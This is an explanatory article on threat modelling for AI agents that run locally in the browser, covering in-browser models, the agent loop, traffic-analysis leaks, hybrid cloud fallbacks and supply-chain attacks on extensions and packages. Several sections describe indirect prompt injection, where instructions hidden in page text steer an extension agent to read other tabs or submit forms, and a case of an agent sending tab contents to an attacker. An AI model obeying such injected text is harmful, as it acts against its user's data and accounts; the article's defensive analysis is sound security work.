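# Threat modelling for AI agents that run in the user's browser: which attacks remain when there is no server

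## What is an AI agent that runs in the browser without a server?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools, such as opening a page or filling in a form, and receive the results. The best-known browser agents, including Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, send what they read to a data centre, where a large model picks the next step. With some other agents, the browser loads the agent's code, runs the language model on the user's own processor or graphics chip, and keeps the conversation on the user's disk. The developer runs no server that receives the user's data. Engineers call software local-first when the main copy of its data is on the user's device. In these agents, the model is there too.

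The appeal of running an agent without a server is privacy from the provider, since a company cannot log or leak a conversation it never received. This does not by itself protect the user from anyone else. Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* describes two small agents built on Chrome's local model. The model sent nothing to Google, but one of the agents still sent the contents of the user's open tabs to an attacker. A local model also does not make the site around it private. Shivam (2026) points out in *Your browser could run AI locally* that a website can run its AI feature on the device and still send search queries and account details to its own servers.

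### Threat models and the four questions

Nobody can say whether an agent is safe until someone specifies what needs protecting and from whom. Security engineers write this down in a threat model, which also states the assumptions the protection depends on and what the system does not try to prevent.

Adam Shostack, who led the design of a threat modelling tool at Microsoft, organises threat modelling around four questions. The first is "What are we working on?" Many people ask what they are *building* instead, as does the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) objects that "building" pulls the whole system into the analysis, including finished parts that are hard to change. His wording suits a browser agent because its developer did not write the browser, the operating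 system or, usually, the model, and can change only the code that joins them.

Shostack deliberately keeps the second question, "What can go wrong?", loose so that people who don't know security jargon can answer it. The third question asks what the team is going to do about each problem. The team can fix it, drop the risky feature, pass the risk to someone else or accept it, and can write down what it will leave alone and why. An attack is in scope if the system's makers undertake to prevent it, limit it or repair the damage. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the time.

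Simone Onofri, who leads W3C's security work, applied the same questions to AI browsers in the slides *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* (Onofri, 2025). The slides include the warning that "attackers simply ignore your threat model", so declaring an attack out of scope does not stop it.

In a threat model, an asset is anything worth protecting. W3C's list for browsers includes passwords, the cookies that keep a user logged in, browsing history, locally stored data, information that websites display and devices on the user's private network. With an agent, the assets also include the conversation and the power to act in the user's name. The attacker may be a hostile website, a malicious extension or a stranger who can only post a comment on someone else's page. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of the system that are trusted to different degrees.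 Most of the work in threat modelling is finding these boundaries and working out what crosses them.

### How a model runs inside a page

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the computer runs a calculation using these weights. Developers shrink the file by storing each weight in fewer bits. At four bits each, three billion weights take up about 1.5 GB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

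WebLLM, an open-source JavaScript framework, lets any web page run such a model using only standard browser features (Ruan, Qin and colleagues, 2024, *WebLLM*). Before any user visits the page, a compiler turns an open model into converted weights and a library of program code, and the developer puts both on a web host. The page downloads them and runs the heavy arithmetic on the graphics chip through WebGPU, a browser interface that works the same way on chips from different vendors. The remaining work, such as keeping the output in a required format, runs on the main processor as WebAssembly, a compact low-level code that browsers execute at close to native speed.

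All this happens in a web worker, a background thread, so the page does not freeze while the model computes. The page and the worker exchange messages in the format of OpenAI's cloud interface. Developers find this convenient, and it means that swapping the local model for a remote one takes very little new code.

Ruan and colleagues ran two models in the browser on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip. They measured 41 tokens per second for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (weights) and 71 for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini, which is 71% and 80% of the speed the same models reached outside the browser. Both speeds are much faster than people read. *3W for In-Browser AI*, a guest post by Baris on Mozilla.ai's blog, reports that an 8-billion-parameter model took two to three minutes to download and start on a first visit, and that Chrome tabs crashed when users switched quickly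 between models. On later visits, the page can skip the download by loading the weights from IndexedDB, a database that the browser provides to each site.

Browser support is no longer much of an obstacle. According to Sims in *WebGPU now works across all major browsers*, WebGPU arrived in version 113 of Chrome and Edge in 2023, and in Safari 26 and Firefox 141 in 2025.

### The model that comes with the browser

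If a web page supplies its own model, the browser has to download it. Browsers do not share such models across domains, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Prompt and Writing Assistance APIs* (2025), so two sites that use the same model each require a separate download. Some browser makers now supply a built-in model instead, which the browser downloads once and offers to pages and extensions through a JavaScript interface called the Prompt API. A page calls one function to open a session and another to send a prompt and get text back.

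Chrome is furthest along. Google's *Chrome 148* (2026) lists the Prompt API among the features for ordinary web pages in the stable release of May 5, 2026, with text, images and audio as input. The model, Gemini Nano, takes up about 4 GB, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026). Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) lists the requirements for downloading it as 22 GB of free disk space and either a graphics chip with more than 4 GB of memory or 16 GB of RAM and four processor cores. Phones are not supported. If free space later falls below 10 GB, Chrome deletes the model and downloads it again when there is room. Security vendor TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that Chrome installs the file without asking and that any HTTPS site can then run the model with no consent prompt.

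On November 19, 2026, Microsoft replaced Phi-4-mini in Edge with the 2.3-billion-parameter Aion Instruct and opened an origin trial, which lets registered sites try an unfinished feature on real visitors (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*). Phi-4-mini needed a graphics chip with 5.5 GB of memory, according to Microsoft's *Prompt API*. When Microsoft (2026) previewed the new model in June, it promised support for weaker chips and for machines with no graphics chip.

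Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, both explicitly oppose the Prompt API, according to a post by Matthias Ott quoted in Hoizey's *Lazy and Prompt* (2026). Clubic's *En toute discrétion, Google voulait standardiser l'IA des navigateurs autour de Gemini* reports that Mozilla worries that developers will tune their prompts to the quirks of Gemini Nano, and that other browsers will then have to adopt the same model or work badly. Mozilla does have an experimental runtime for local models in Firefox Nightly, its test edition, as Shivam notes. For now, an agent meant to work in all four browsers must be able to supply its own model.

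Mynavi News' *Microsoft Edgeに「オンデバイスAI」の新設定、AI機能の利用をオン・オフ可能に？* (2026) reported that the Prompt API was still a community group's draft in October. Browsers already differ on who may use a built-in model. Mediasat's *Opera adds WebAI, letting websites run AI models locally* (2026) reports that in Opera's early version, the browser downloads nothing until the user turns the feature on, and each website must then ask for permission, much as it would for the webcam.

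### One turn of the agent loop

A model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a program reads that output and carries out the actions it specifies.

An invented note-taking assistant has four tools, which are actions that the program lets the model request. *Read tab* returns the text of a page, *fill* types into a form field, *click* presses a button or a link, and *fetch* sends a request to a web address. Mint Security gave its agents nearly the same set, and most general-purpose browser agents will have something similar. The user has a shop's order page open in another tab and types "Add the delivery date to my notes." One turn then runs as follows.

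1. **Prompt.** The program joins the developer's instructions, a description of the four tools and the user's request into a single text, and passes it to the model.
2. **Tool request.** The model puts out a short structured text that names *read tab* and the order page. The Prompt API helps here: it accepts a schema, a description of the required format, and constrains the output to fit, so the program can parse it.
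3. **Execution.** Ordinary JavaScript finds the tab and extracts its text. If the developer wants a check on whether the agent may do this, the check belongs here.
4. **Result.** The program adds the page's text to the conversation and calls the model again, which starts the next turn.

In the next turn the model might request *fill* with the delivery date, then *click* on the save button, and finally signal that the job is done. Mint Security outlines a run like this with seven calls to the model. Its other agent called the model once for a list of actions, and the program executed the whole list without showing the model any results. The firm found this simpler arrangement more reliable with small models, although commercial agents do not generally work that way.

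Text from web pages enters the prompt in the fourth step. By the second turn, the model's input contains text from the developer, the user and the shop's page. A long task can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. Chrome then drops the oldest exchanges but keeps the developer's system prompt, so it can drop the user's original request while keeping text from a web page.

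### Origins, extensions and injected instructions

Browsers have long kept websites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one origin reading the data of another. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in an address, so `https://shop.example` and `https://bank.example` are different origins, and so are the `http` and `https` versions of the same site. The policy does much less to stop scripts sending data. A page can usually send a request to any address on the internet, even when the browser will not let it read the reply.

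Extensions, which are small programs that the user installs in the browser, are the deliberate exception. With a host permission, the browser lets an extension read and change pages on particular sites. The single pattern `<all_urls>` covers every site, so an assistant meant to help everywhere has an obvious reason to request it.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but not the text a model reads. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in that text, such as in a comment under an article, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. It works because instructions and page text reach the model as one stream of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. Mint Security credits the term to Greshake and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to describe attacks on Bing Chat.

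### Three designs for the same assistant

How much an injected instruction can do depends on where the agent runs. A *page assistant* runs inside one web page and can do only what that page can do. An *extension agent* runs as a browser extension and can read or act on other sites the user has open. A *hybrid agent* keeps its loop and its data on the device but sends some or all prompts to a remote model. A hybrid can be a page or an extension. The table assumes an extension with permission for every site, because that setup exposes the most data to the remote model.

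| The note assistant's tools | Page assistant | Extension agent | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tab | The notes page only | Any open tab its host permission covers | The same tabs, whose text can then go to the model's provider |
| Fill and click | Fields and buttons on the notes page | Forms on other sites, with the user logged in | The same forms, at the request of a remote model |
| Fetch | Can send almost anywhere; can read replies only from its own site and from sites that allow it | Can send almost anywhere; can also read replies from permitted sites | As for the extension agent |
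| Where the model runs | On the device | On the device | Partly or wholly on a provider's server |

The page assistant can do the delivery-date task only if the user pastes the order into the notes page. This limit makes the assistant less useful and is also why an attacker gains much less by taking it over. The extension agent does the task easily, but with the same four tools it could also read a bank balance or press "send" on a transfer form.

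The hybrid agent looks identical on screen, but at the fourth step of the loop it sends the prompt, including the order page, off the device. Mint Security points out that cloud agents in general send whatever they read to the vendor on the next turn, even without an attack.

Hybrid agents, which combine a local model with a cloud service, may well become common because small models are weak. Microsoft promotes this design as "hybrid intelligence", according to Kiến Thức's *Microsoft đưa mô hình AI 2,3 tỷ tham số*. The local model handles easy tasks, and the developer can switch to a cloud service when a task is too hard or the device is too slow. In Chromium's *Intent to Ship*, the notice proposing the release of the Prompt API, Chrome's engineers expect developers to write substitutes, some backed by cloud services, for browsers that lack the API. The same page could then run its model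 locally in Chrome and remotely in Safari, and users would have trouble telling where it was running.

### Where the boundaries run

All three can be placed within W3C's threat model for the Web, which divides a browser into parts with different powers, though the exact boundaries differ somewhat between browsers.

The browser process has the most privileges. It draws the address bar and the permission prompts, enforces policy, and controls access to files and saved passwords. Web pages run in separate page processes, inside a sandbox that restricts what they can reach. W3C's model accepts that a page process may be compromised, and the sandbox is meant to limit the damage. A page assistant runs entirely inside a page process, as does the code that drives a WebLLM model. Extensions run in their own context, with more privileges than a page but fewer than the browser process.

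An agent's checks can run in the privileged browser process or in a sandboxed page, and W3C stresses that the two are not equivalent. Suppose the note assistant shows a box that reads "Allow this click?" If the page assistant draws the box, any hostile script that gets into the page can alter it or press the button. The script cannot do either to a browser permission prompt.

Site storage is another compartment, where the browser keeps cookies, cached files and databases such as IndexedDB, generally separated by origin. It holds the user's notes, the chat history and any model weights the page has downloaded. The network is the boundary with remote servers, which supply the page's code and receive whatever the page sends. The operating system sits beneath the browser, which runs with the user's privileges. W3C notes that other programs on the machine may be able to read the browser's data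 from disk or memory, bypassing the browser's checks.

W3C's map has five kinds of process, and none of them is a language model. A model that a page loads belongs with that page, while a built-in model belongs to the browser and takes prompts from unrelated pages. An extension agent is the hardest to place because it copies text from many sites into one prompt. The browser may keep a shop, a bank and a stranger's blog comment in separate processes with separate storage, but no boundary separates their text inside the prompt.

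## Which exposures disappear with the provider's server, and which connections remain?

A company that runs an AI assistant on its own servers holds many people's conversations in one place, where thieves, employees, courts and occasionally other customers can access them. The developer of a local agent keeps no such store, but the device still makes other connections, some of which can carry the user's words.

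### Exposures that need a server

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text. A local agent's conversations are stored on each user's own device. A laptop may well be easier to break into than a data centre, but a thief would have to break into every device separately to get everyone's conversations.

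Providers also let staff and contractors read some conversations to rate the answers or investigate abuse. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors reviewing chats with Meta's AI had seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. The developer of a local agent has no conversations for contractors to read unless a user pastes one into a bug report.

Courts can demand whatever a company stores. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, written by people who were not parties to the case. A developer that keeps no logs cannot comply with such an order. A court can still demand the user's own device, but then the user usually knows about it.

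Leaks between customers happen because a provider runs many people's prompts on the same machines. To save time, the server may keep intermediate results from recent prompts. If a new prompt starts the same way as a recent one, the server skips part of the calculation and answers sooner. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) summarises an attack by Zheng and colleagues that exploits this shortcut. The attacker sends guessed prompts to a machine that also serves the victim and times the replies. An unusually fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a similar prompt. A model on the user's device serves no other customers, although several websites may share it.

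### What encrypted traffic reveals

Even if the provider keeps every conversation safe, its answers have to cross a network. TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, hides the words but not how many there are:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Chatbots usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, so an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi, sees a long series of message sizes and the time between them. Earlier researchers reconstructed 27% of responses from the lengths of individual tokens, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how organisations can find unapproved agents on their machines.

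McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tried to identify the topic of a user's question from packet sizes and timings alone. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different phrasings, mixed in 11,716 unrelated Quora questions, and trained classifiers on the resulting traffic. They scored the classifiers on a scale that reaches 100% when every money-laundering conversation ranks above all the others. The score exceeded 98% for 17 of the 28 models. They also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, a spy could identify 5–20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models.

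The attack detects a single topic, which the eavesdropper has to choose in advance and collect training examples for. An authority looking for people who ask about a banned subject would be willing to do both. Google's and Amazon's models leaked less, perhaps because their servers send tokens in larger batches. Batching, random padding and fake packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. Some providers have since added countermeasures.

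Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested the broader question of what kind of task the user is doing. Using 60,000 encrypted exchanges, their classifier picked the right category out of six, such as summarising or writing code, 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. It also identified, with 97.7% accuracy, which of ten models had answered. These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because each category had only ten prompts, the researchers ran the models on their own server, and the attacker knew all the possible answers and where each exchange began and ended.

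When the model runs in the browser, its tokens travel from a background worker to the page and never reach the network, so there are no packets to measure.

### The connections that remain

An agent without its own server still has to get its code and model from somewhere, and it may use the web for its tasks. The table lists the usual connections. Every operator also sees the device's IP address and the time of the request.

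| Connection | When it happens | What else the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the page | On each visit, unless the browser has stored a copy | The browser version and any login cookie for that site |
| Host of the weights | On first use, and again if the browser has deleted the files | Which model the user downloads and usually which site requested it |
| Package network (a public host for code libraries) | When the page loads a library from it | Which library and version, and usually which site requested it |
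| Telemetry | During use and after errors | Speed, crashes and features used, and sometimes text that an error report picked up |
| Update checks | On a schedule, in the background | Versions of the browser, the extension or the model |
| Sync | When synced data changes | Whatever the agent puts in synced storage, unless the user's own passphrase encrypts it |
| Web tools | When the agent searches or opens a page | Search terms, or the pages requested and the user's cookies for that site |
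| Remote fallback | When the local model is missing, slow or too weak | The whole prompt |

The first three operators normally learn that somebody opened the agent, but not what they typed. Even that can be sensitive, because a browser that fetches weights from another site usually sends the host the name of the site that requested them. The host may then learn that someone at a particular IP address uses an assistant for people with depression. These operators could learn far more by changing the files they deliver.

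A built-in model is better in this respect because its download tells Google very little about what the user plans to do with it. Google delivers the same file to everybody, and Chrome may fetch it before the user has opened any agent. *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a post on the blog That Privacy Guy, objects to this unrequested download. Mehrotra (2026), in *Google quietly rewrote Chrome’s AI documentation*, reported in August that Google's revised help page explains when Chrome downloads the model and how to stop the download and remove the file.

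Telemetry and sync can easily send user data to a server accidentally. An error reporter that records the variables in memory during a crash may record the prompt too. A developer may use Chrome's synced extension storage to make the user's notes available on a second computer, which puts a copy on Google's servers.

Web tools often reveal the most in normal use. A search engine has to receive the query to answer it, and someone who sees only which servers the agent contacts can still infer a lot about the user's request. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that research a question by visiting many websites. Such an agent visits 70–140 domains in a pattern quite unlike a person's browsing. Using only the addresses and timings, the researchers' attack recovered more than 73% of the functional and domain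 knowledge in the user's prompt, by their own measure of similarity. Over several sessions, it also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. It still worked when the observer missed part of the traffic. Running the model locally does not prevent this attack. An assistant that opens one shop's order page reveals much less because it makes fewer requests.

The remote fallback is the worst entry in the table for privacy because it sends the full prompt to a company the user may never have heard of. Developers can at least ask the user before using it.

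### Recording the traffic

A claim that nothing leaves the device is unusually easy to test. In *Browser Immune System (BIS)*, Mayoral-Vilches and Worrel (2026) tested this claim for a browser extension that checks web pages for phishing and malicious scripts, using a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on the user's graphics chip. They loaded the model and had it answer twelve quick classification questions and write three longer answers. They then checked the browser's performance entries, which list the files a page has fetched, with timings.

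The observed connections went to two hosts. One was a server on the local machine, which supplied the 2.44 GB of model weights. The other was a public package network, which supplied two code libraries to a standalone demo page. The extension includes both libraries, so it does not need that connection. No question, answer or page text was sent anywhere.

The recorded session is decent evidence that the model itself runs locally, but it tested the model on short pieces of text and does not cover ordinary use of the extension. The weights also came from the same laptop, whereas a user who loads the published files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, contacts at least one more host.

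Performance entries also miss things. Each page and each background worker has its own list, so a tester who checks only the page will overlook requests from the worker that runs the model. The lists leave out WebSocket connections, which a page can use to send messages continuously, and they leave out the browser's own traffic. A hostile page can clear its list. They suit developers who are checking their own code, but someone testing a stranger's agent should use an intercepting proxy. This is a program that sits between the browser and the internet and decrypts the traffic with a certificate that the tester installs. Chrome can also export a log of its own network activity. A reasonable test goes like this:

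1. **Start clean.** Use a new browser profile and begin recording before the first visit. Otherwise, stored files will hide some of the connections.
2. **Plant a phrase.** Put an odd made-up phrase in the prompt and another in a test web page, then search everything the browser sends for both. Code can encode or encrypt text before sending it, so any large upload needs an explanation even if neither phrase turns up.
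3. **Use everything.** Try each tool, cause an error, and turn on sync. Repeat the test on a device that is too weak for the local model, since that is where a fallback would appear.
4. **Disconnect.** Once the model has loaded, turn off the network and ask a question that needs no website. A local model will still answer.
5. **Reconnect and wait.** Leave the agent open for a day. This catches update checks and any text that the agent stored up while it was offline.

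Disconnecting takes a few seconds and needs no special software, so it is the test ordinary users are most likely to run. It shows that the device *can* answer alone, but not that it does so when a connection is available. Even the full recording applies only to the code the tester received that day.

### How a hybrid agent brings the exposures back

A hybrid agent normally resends the whole conversation to the remote model at each turn, so the provider receives the same page repeatedly. After the note-taking assistant has read the order page, the provider receives that page when the model chooses the form field, when it chooses the save button, and when it reports that the job is done.

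*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the same flow in a commercial browser. It divides Comet into the user's machine, which holds cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chats and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history carry data between them. A hybrid agent may have no chat history on a server, but it has the same kind of tools and sends their results the same way.

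Most of the exposures that the local design removed therefore return. The model's provider can suffer a breach, show prompts to its staff or receive a court order, and an eavesdropper can analyse the encrypted answers. The harm depends partly on how long the provider keeps prompts. The agent's developer may still receive nothing, so it can truthfully say "we never see your data" even if its product sends every page to the model's provider.

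Developers accept this because small models are much worse at agent tasks. In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with a local model of 9 billion parameters in OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 62.3% on PinchBench, a set of everyday agent tasks, and from 58.0% to 19.2% on the harder GAIA benchmark. Adapting the prompts, tools and settings to the small model raised the scores to 88.4% and 41.5%.

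Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *OpenJarvis* describes a framework for agents that run on the user's computer, with a dashboard in the browser. The framework is meant to run locally by default, "calling the cloud only when truly necessary". In ordinary use, the model, the agent loop and the memory all stay on the device. Tools may still contact outside services, and a scanner checks what they send for credentials and personal details.

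The main exception is a tuning phase, in which a large cloud model studies records of the local agent's failures and proposes improvements. The user chooses which kinds of records it may see, the system excludes data sources marked as sensitive by default, and the scanner removes personal details before the records are sent. A user who wants to avoid the cloud can tune with a larger local model, possibly with worse results. This is about as good as a remote exception gets, because it is optional and limited in time, but it still relies on the scanner. Software can find an account number fairly easily, but a paragraph about a family quarrel may identify people without naming them.

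Other hybrids decide question by question whether to use the remote model, and that decision can leak information. Suppose an agent answers most questions locally but sends medical ones to a larger model. Anyone who sees a request go out learns that the question was probably medical. *AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses this leak using differential privacy, which requires that changing one detail of the input change the probability of any visible outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. Gaikwad proves that no fixed rule of this kind can meet the standard, because changing one word can raise the probability of a request from 0 to 1, which no finite factor allows.

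The remedy is to randomize whether the agent contacts the remote model. At ε = 1, the signal an observer sees would match the agent's real decision 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The agent would have to send some dummy requests and sometimes go without the remote model when it needed it.

Gaikwad also proposes replacing names and dates at random before a prompt leaves the device, but this quickly makes the prompt less accurate. With 365 possible delivery dates and ε = 5, the weakest fixed privacy setting in Gaikwad's simulations, the remote model would see the correct date only 29% of the time.

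### The half-sentence that Google removed from Chrome

In May 2026, a wording change in Chrome's settings started an argument about whether the browser's local AI was still private. The settings page in version 147 described AI models that run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers", but version 148 omitted those words. Reddit users spotted the change, and the German news site heise online reported in its article *Chrome* that it had confirmed the change on one of the newsroom's Macs. Heise online could not establish the reason, but suggested that Google might want to combine local answers with results from cloud models, or might be preparing for the Prompt API.

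The blog That Privacy Guy treated the deletion as the withdrawal of a binding promise. It argued that if people left the feature on because Google had assured them that their data stayed on the device, Google was bound by that assurance.

Google's product manager for the built-in AI interfaces said, in response to privacy concerns, that Chrome sends no logs of prompts or answers to any server, even for training. Chrome does collect metrics on the interfaces' performance, stability and general use, subject to the user's existing preferences.

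The deletion doesn't show that Chrome began uploading prompts, and neither heise online nor That Privacy Guy reported traffic showing that it had. There is also a possible innocent explanation. Version 148 opened the Prompt API to ordinary web pages, and a page that uses the model can send the prompt and the answer to its own server, which is Google's if the page belongs to Google. That made the old sentence too broad to be safe, even if the model worked as before. Google could have replaced it with a narrower promise about what the browser itself sends. Instead, Google deleted it, leaving users with a product manager's statement in place of a commitment in the settings.

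### What defenders lose

A provider can use the same logs that put users at risk to detect attacks. If one hidden instruction turns up in a thousand users' sessions, the provider can find the web page it came from, block it and warn the people affected. With a local agent, the same attack appears as separate incidents on a thousand devices, and the developer learns of it only if a user reports it.

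Employers also lose visibility of the agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* examines how much an organisation can learn about agents from its network traffic. Even for agents that use cloud models, the organisation needs a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and it gets only a probability, with no indication of which program or person was responsible. A simple alternative is a rule on each computer that raises an alarm when a program looks up the address of an AI provider and then opens a command line. This rule would miss a wholly local agent, which never looks up that address.

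Detection can move onto the device, as in the Browser Immune System, an extension that gave the expected verdict on seven of eight test sites. On eleven real web pages, however, two of its seven questions produced false alarms on ordinary scripts and login forms. A local detector also has access to only one user's pages, which makes a spreading attack hard to recognise.

Removing the server also removes account suspension as a defence. A cloud provider can notice someone testing thousands of malicious prompts and close their account. A local agent may not have accounts, and an attacker can practise on a private copy of the same model for as long as they need.

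Repairs take longer to reach users when there is no server. When McDonald and Bar Or reported their traffic attack, providers could protect every user by changing their servers, without anyone installing anything. The developer of a page assistant can do nearly the same, because most users get the new code the next time they load the page. An extension update has to go through the browser's store and then be installed on each device. If the fault is in the weights, every user has to download them again, which would take more than three minutes for the Browser Immune System's model at 100 megabits per second. If the fault is in a built-in model, the developer has to wait for the browser maker to fix it.

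Developers can recover some of this by asking users to report suspicious sessions. A useful report will often contain the conversation and the text of the page that caused the problem, so users should be able to read and edit it before they send it.

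## Who can change the code and the model that the browser loads?

A developer can quickly repair a page assistant through its web host. Anyone else who gains control of that host can deliver an assistant that looks identical and runs the same local model but copies every conversation.

A web page has no installed version, so the browser downloads the code from the host when the user visits and runs whatever it receives. HTTPS ensures that the code came from whoever controls the site's address and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that it is the same code the site served yesterday or serves to other visitors. *Trust on Reload* (2026), a study of web applications that keep secrets in the browser, concludes that a malicious, coerced or hacked server can start stealing those secrets at any time and leave no evidence.

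An attacker can also change what the browser loads without breaking into the host. Someone who takes over the domain name can point it at a different machine and get a valid certificate for the domain. Someone who breaks into the build process, the automated steps that turn source code into the published files, can add code that the developer never sees. Much of the code in a typical JavaScript project also comes from packages, libraries that other people publish on a public registry called npm.

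Landau's *Web-based cryptography is always snake oil* calls a cryptosystem incoherent if the party it is supposed to protect against also distributes the software. By that standard, a local assistant cannot protect users from its own developer. This is correct if the developer is dishonest, but local execution still makes spying harder. With no logs to search, the developer has to write and publish spying code, which reaches only people who use the assistant afterwards, though it can read any old conversations they have stored.

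### One malicious update, delivered in different ways

Suppose an attacker gets the note-taking assistant's hosting password on Monday evening and adds a few lines to the code that appends text to the conversation, so that it also sends a copy elsewhere. When the user opens the notes page on Tuesday morning, the address and padlock look the same, and the model still answers on the device at its usual speed. But the new script runs in the assistant's own origin, so the browser lets it open the database of notes and old chats, and it copies those too. A tester who recorded the traffic on Monday afternoon would correctly have found nothing wrong, because the code had not yet changed.

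The attacker can send the altered file to just one person, whom the host recognises by a login cookie or an IP address. *WAIT* (2021), an earlier proposal for checking web applications, notes that victims cannot easily compare their code with what other users received. If the attacker later restores the original file, the only remaining copy of the malicious one may be in the victim's browser cache.

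How quickly the update arrives, and whether anybody looks at it first, depends on how the developer distributes the assistant.

| | Ordinary page | Cached offline page | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can publish a change | Anyone who controls the host, domain, build process or a package | The same people | Anyone who controls the store account, upload key, build process or a package |
| When users get it | The next time they load the page | Soon after they next open the page with a connection | Usually within hours or days, even if they never open the assistant |
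| Outside check | None | None | Store review |
| Sending one person a different version | Easy | Easy | Hard for the extension itself, easy for anything it downloads later |
| What the new code can take | The assistant's notes and chats | The same | Also data from every site the extension may read |

A cached offline page relies on a service worker, a script stored in the browser that can supply the page's files without a connection. The site still controls the page, even though it looks like an installed program. When the user opens the page online, the browser requests the worker's script from the host and installs the new version if even one byte has changed. The new worker normally waits until the user has closed the site's tabs, but its code can skip the wait. Caching therefore delays the attack only slightly, and protects only people who stay offline.

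Extensions update in the background. If an update requires significant new permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. This protects users if an update to a dark-mode button requires permission to read every website. An extension agent already has that permission, so a malicious update could use it without asking the user again.

### How attackers took over real packages and extensions

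Trust Wallet's browser extension for cryptocurrency resembles a local agent in that users keep their secret keys on their own devices. According to Trust Wallet, a worm called Sha1-Hulud spread through npm packages in November 2025 and exposed the company's development secrets. These gave an attacker the extension's source code and the key for uploading new versions to the Chrome Web Store.

The attacker registered `metrics-trustwallet.com`, which sounds like an ordinary telemetry server, and altered the extension to send wallet data there. The attacker uploaded the altered version, 2.68, directly to the store, so Trust Wallet's own release checks never ran. It passed Google's review, and the store released it automatically on December 24. The next day, outside investigators reported the first thefts. Trust Wallet then republished the clean version 2.67 as 2.69 so that browsers would install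 it as an update. The attacker had stolen about $8.5 million from 2,520 wallet addresses.

A similar update to a note-taking assistant could easily have lasted longer, because people notice missing money quickly but have no reason to notice that someone has copied their notes.

A larger outbreak began on August 4, 2026, when attackers used a maintainer's hijacked account to publish a malicious version of keyv, a popular storage library. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how the malware ran when a developer installed the package, searched the machine for passwords and keys, and used stolen npm credentials to infect more packages. Two days later, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported over 1,300 affected package versions, with 2 billion combined monthly downloads.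 The download figure measures the packages' popularity, and presumably far fewer machines were infected.

The attackers left keyv's ordinary code intact. An assistant built with it could have reached users without any spying code inside, even though the attackers already had the developer's publishing keys. Trust Wallet's experience shows what can happen a month after such a theft. Other package attacks target visitors directly. In September 2025, attackers added code to chalk, debug and other popular packages. The code ran in people's browsers and replaced the destination addresses of cryptocurrency payments.

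Avoiding obscure packages does little to protect against malicious dependencies. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports on Databricks' analysis of about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of them but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure.

Attackers can also buy an extension that already has users. *Popular Chrome extension "Save Image as Type" was hijacked* (Sims) describes an extension with over a million users whose ownership changed in November 2025. The new owners added code to collect commissions on the users' shopping.

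The developer of ShotBird, a screenshot extension with 800 users, had advertised that all processing happened locally. The Hacker News' *Chrome Extension Turns Malicious After Ownership Transfer* (2026) reports that after the extension changed owners, an update captured what users typed into web forms and showed them a fake Chrome update that installed malware. A related extension, QuickLens, checked a server for new code every five minutes. The malicious code never appeared in QuickLens's source files, so a reviewer could not have found it by reading them.

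### What hashes, fixed versions and reviews catch

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows how to make a second file that matches. Subresource Integrity (SRI), specified in W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), uses hashes to check the files a page loads. The developer writes a script's expected hash into the page, and the browser refuses to run the script if its hash differs.

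Subresource Integrity (SRI) works well when the assistant loads a library from a public package network and someone tampers with that network's copy. It doesn't protect against someone who controls the page, because the page contains the expected hash and the attacker can change both the hash and the library. Cloudflare compares this to downloading an operating system and checking it against a hash on the same website. To detect this attack, the browser must get the hash from a source the attacker does not control.

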